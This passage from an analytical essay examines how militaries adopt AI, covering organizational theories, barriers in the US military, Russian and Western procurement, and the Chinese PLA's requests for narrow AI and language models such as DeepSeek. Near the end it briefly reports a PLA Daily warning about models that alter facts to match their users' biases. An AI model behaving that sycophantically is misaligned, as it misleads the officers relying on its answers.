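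Cyber operations may be where frontier models matter most. They depend on code, which these models handle best, and an operation that reads an enemy's messages or shuts down a radar could change a battle without appearing in any count of strikes. Attackers and victims both have reasons to keep such operations secret. The main doubt is whether they need the most capable models, because smaller ones found some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos found. The best model could still provide an advantage if it alone can find a flaw that opens a network its owners consider safe, but defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaw first. There appears to be no public measure of what frontier models have added to cyber operations in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran.

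### The argument for organization

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that military advantage depends on a state's capacity to spread a technology, according to Steckler's summary of his work. Ding calls the idea that advantage comes from inventing the technology the "innovation fallacy". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in his adoption-capacity theory that the speed of adoption depends on money and on the organizational changes needed to use a technology at scale. In his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, quoted by Defense One, Anthony King complains that much of the literature has "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored its organizational side.

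The formula for a partly equipped drone fleet, 1 − *f* + *fm*, can express this idea. Here *m* is how many times as effective a tool makes its users, which depends largely on technology, and *f* is the share of the force that has the tool, which depends largely on organization. A tool that makes its users five times as effective raises output by 40 percent if a tenth of the units have it, while one that only doubles their effectiveness raises output by 50 percent if half have it.

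Steckler sorts the barriers to adoption in the US military into eight kinds. His examples come mostly from drones and other unmanned vehicles. The last column of the table is a judgment about whether each barrier holds back language models or AI on drones more.

| Barrier | Example | Holds back more |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes | Drones |
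| Culture | Army aviation treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Drones |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared the purchase of one attack drone | Drones |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of an old drone | Both |
| Industry | One manufacturer says drones cost 100 times more to build in the US | Drones |
| Testing | A drone helicopter flew within a year but needed six more years of testing | Drones |
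| Integration | A warship's captain delayed an AI update during fighting in 2024 | Both |
| Oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for clearance to fire | Both |

Language models face fewer of these barriers because staff can use them on computers they already have. This helps explain why the Pentagon's chatbot portal reached 1.7 million people while the Replicator Initiative delivered only hundreds of drones. However, ease of adoption does not measure a tool's value, since an army may adopt the easier tool first even if the harder one would help it more.

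The faster AI improves, the more an army loses by adopting it slowly. At METR's rate of progress, an army that takes a year to approve and install each new model works with one that handles tasks about a tenth as long as the newest model can. That delay would more than cancel out a seven-month lead in research. Task length is only a rough guide to military value, but the comparison shows why the country with the best AI laboratories can still have a military staff that is not the best equipped.

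Ruzic compares three ways of buying military AI. Western governments put compliance, testing and oversight first, and their programs take five to ten years. Russia tests weapons in battle and changes them within weeks. China, in his account, combines an advanced civilian industry with central state direction. He treats Ukraine separately because its methods depend on a war for survival. He concludes that Russia's constraints forced it into choices that made its weapons more effective in battle.

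His evidence is uneven. The Lancet's hit rate is a Russian claim, and he infers the Chinese model from public signs because outsiders can't see how the institutions work. He also calculates that a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 munition that destroys one. This assumes that the munition never misses. At the claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent, the munition would cost about $38,600 per hit, and at 20 percent, $150,000. The calculation also leaves out the Reaper's missiles, which would raise its cost, and its surveillance work, which has its own value. He presents Replicator as an example of fast American buying, although it delivered little.

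A broader difficulty with the theory is that analysts can label whatever the winner did "good organization." To avoid this, they need measures they can record before they know the result, such as the time from prototype to front line. Steckler reports that Ukraine cut the time for testing and approving unmanned systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. Even Ukraine had to learn good organization under pressure, and some of its senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fiber-optic ones, because they seemed too primitive.

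The main objection to the organizational argument is that it explains who gains but not which technology they gain from. Its defenders can reply that the two questions overlap, because each technology requires different organizational changes. Guided drones need factories, trained crews and radio planning, while a chatbot needs little more than an account. But this reply doesn't apply to comparisons between similar crews in the same army, some with a tool and some without it.

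### China as a test of the three arguments

China has near-frontier laboratories and a huge drone industry, so it can show which kind of AI a well-funded military chooses when it has access to both narrow AI and frontier models. Its military has not fought a major war since 1979, so there are no hit rates or strike counts to show how well those choices work in combat.

CSET found that Chinese defense experts writing between 2020 and 2022 worried that their military was behind the United States in fielding AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Many are for tools that are probably narrow, such as software that recognizes targets in satellite images, combines readings from several sensors or detects submarines in sonar data. The requests particularly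 emphasize finding US ships and submarines.

This only loosely fits the argument for narrow AI. The researchers did not count the requests by technique, and the list excludes classified work. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

The PLA has asked for language models since at least October 2024, when a notice called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices over six months that named DeepSeek. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters could not verify all the notices, and Taiwan News reports that Reuters found about a dozen itself. Even dozens of notices are a tiny share on a platform that posts around 25,000 a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months.

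The tasks range from paperwork to command. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek in software that commands a group of unmanned vehicles. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes a US congressional report on similar records. One notice called for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" on a cyber range, a network for practice. Another called for four Chinese model families to run on an internal network with no internet connection.

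There is much less public evidence of use. The congressional committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and Cheung and Lau call its adoption "nascent". The clearest use they describe is in industry, where a senior engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek for aircraft research.

Chinese military researchers have also run into the limits found in American tests. Experts at an artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. They preferred V3 for these platforms, although it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Their comparison is doubtful, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are the same size. But models of that size are too large for small platforms, which supports the claim that small models suit the front.

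US laboratories have contributed to Chinese systems indirectly. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, judges that this practice plays an important but not decisive role in China's AI industry. He adds that Chinese papers appear one or two years after the work, so they understate what researchers can do now.

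Whether access to frontier models has mattered militarily depends on how good a model the PLA needs. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the PLA uses models from China's leading laboratories, so restricting those laboratories' access to US chips would also slow the PLA. But one of their examples suggests that weaker models are sometimes enough. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support research with models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, which were far smaller than the leading models of the time and which anyone could download. A laboratory content with such models would lose little if China's best model arrived a few months later, though planning staff might lose more. The newer notices name whole model families, so they don't show what size of model the PLA now runs.

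Military advantage also depends on what the opponent has. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), says the gap between Chinese and US language models narrowed in 2024. If both militaries can use models of similar quality, having them may help both equally, and the advantage will go to the one that uses them better.

On paper, China's approach resembles what Ding's theory recommends. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than build a general intelligence. The PLA also buys from outside the traditional defense industry. CSET studied 338 of its AI suppliers and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. These suppliers together won 764 contracts, more than any other category. But a three-month deadline for a prototype is little evidence of how soon the PLA's brigades will learn to use the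 finished product.

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also sees AI decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers, whereas the organizational argument would predict that AI cannot make up for poor organization. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the PLA's own newspaper, the PLA Daily, called for action against models that alter facts to match their users' biases. Weak officers would be the least likely to notice such answers, so a language model may be least useful to the officers the PLA most wants it to help.
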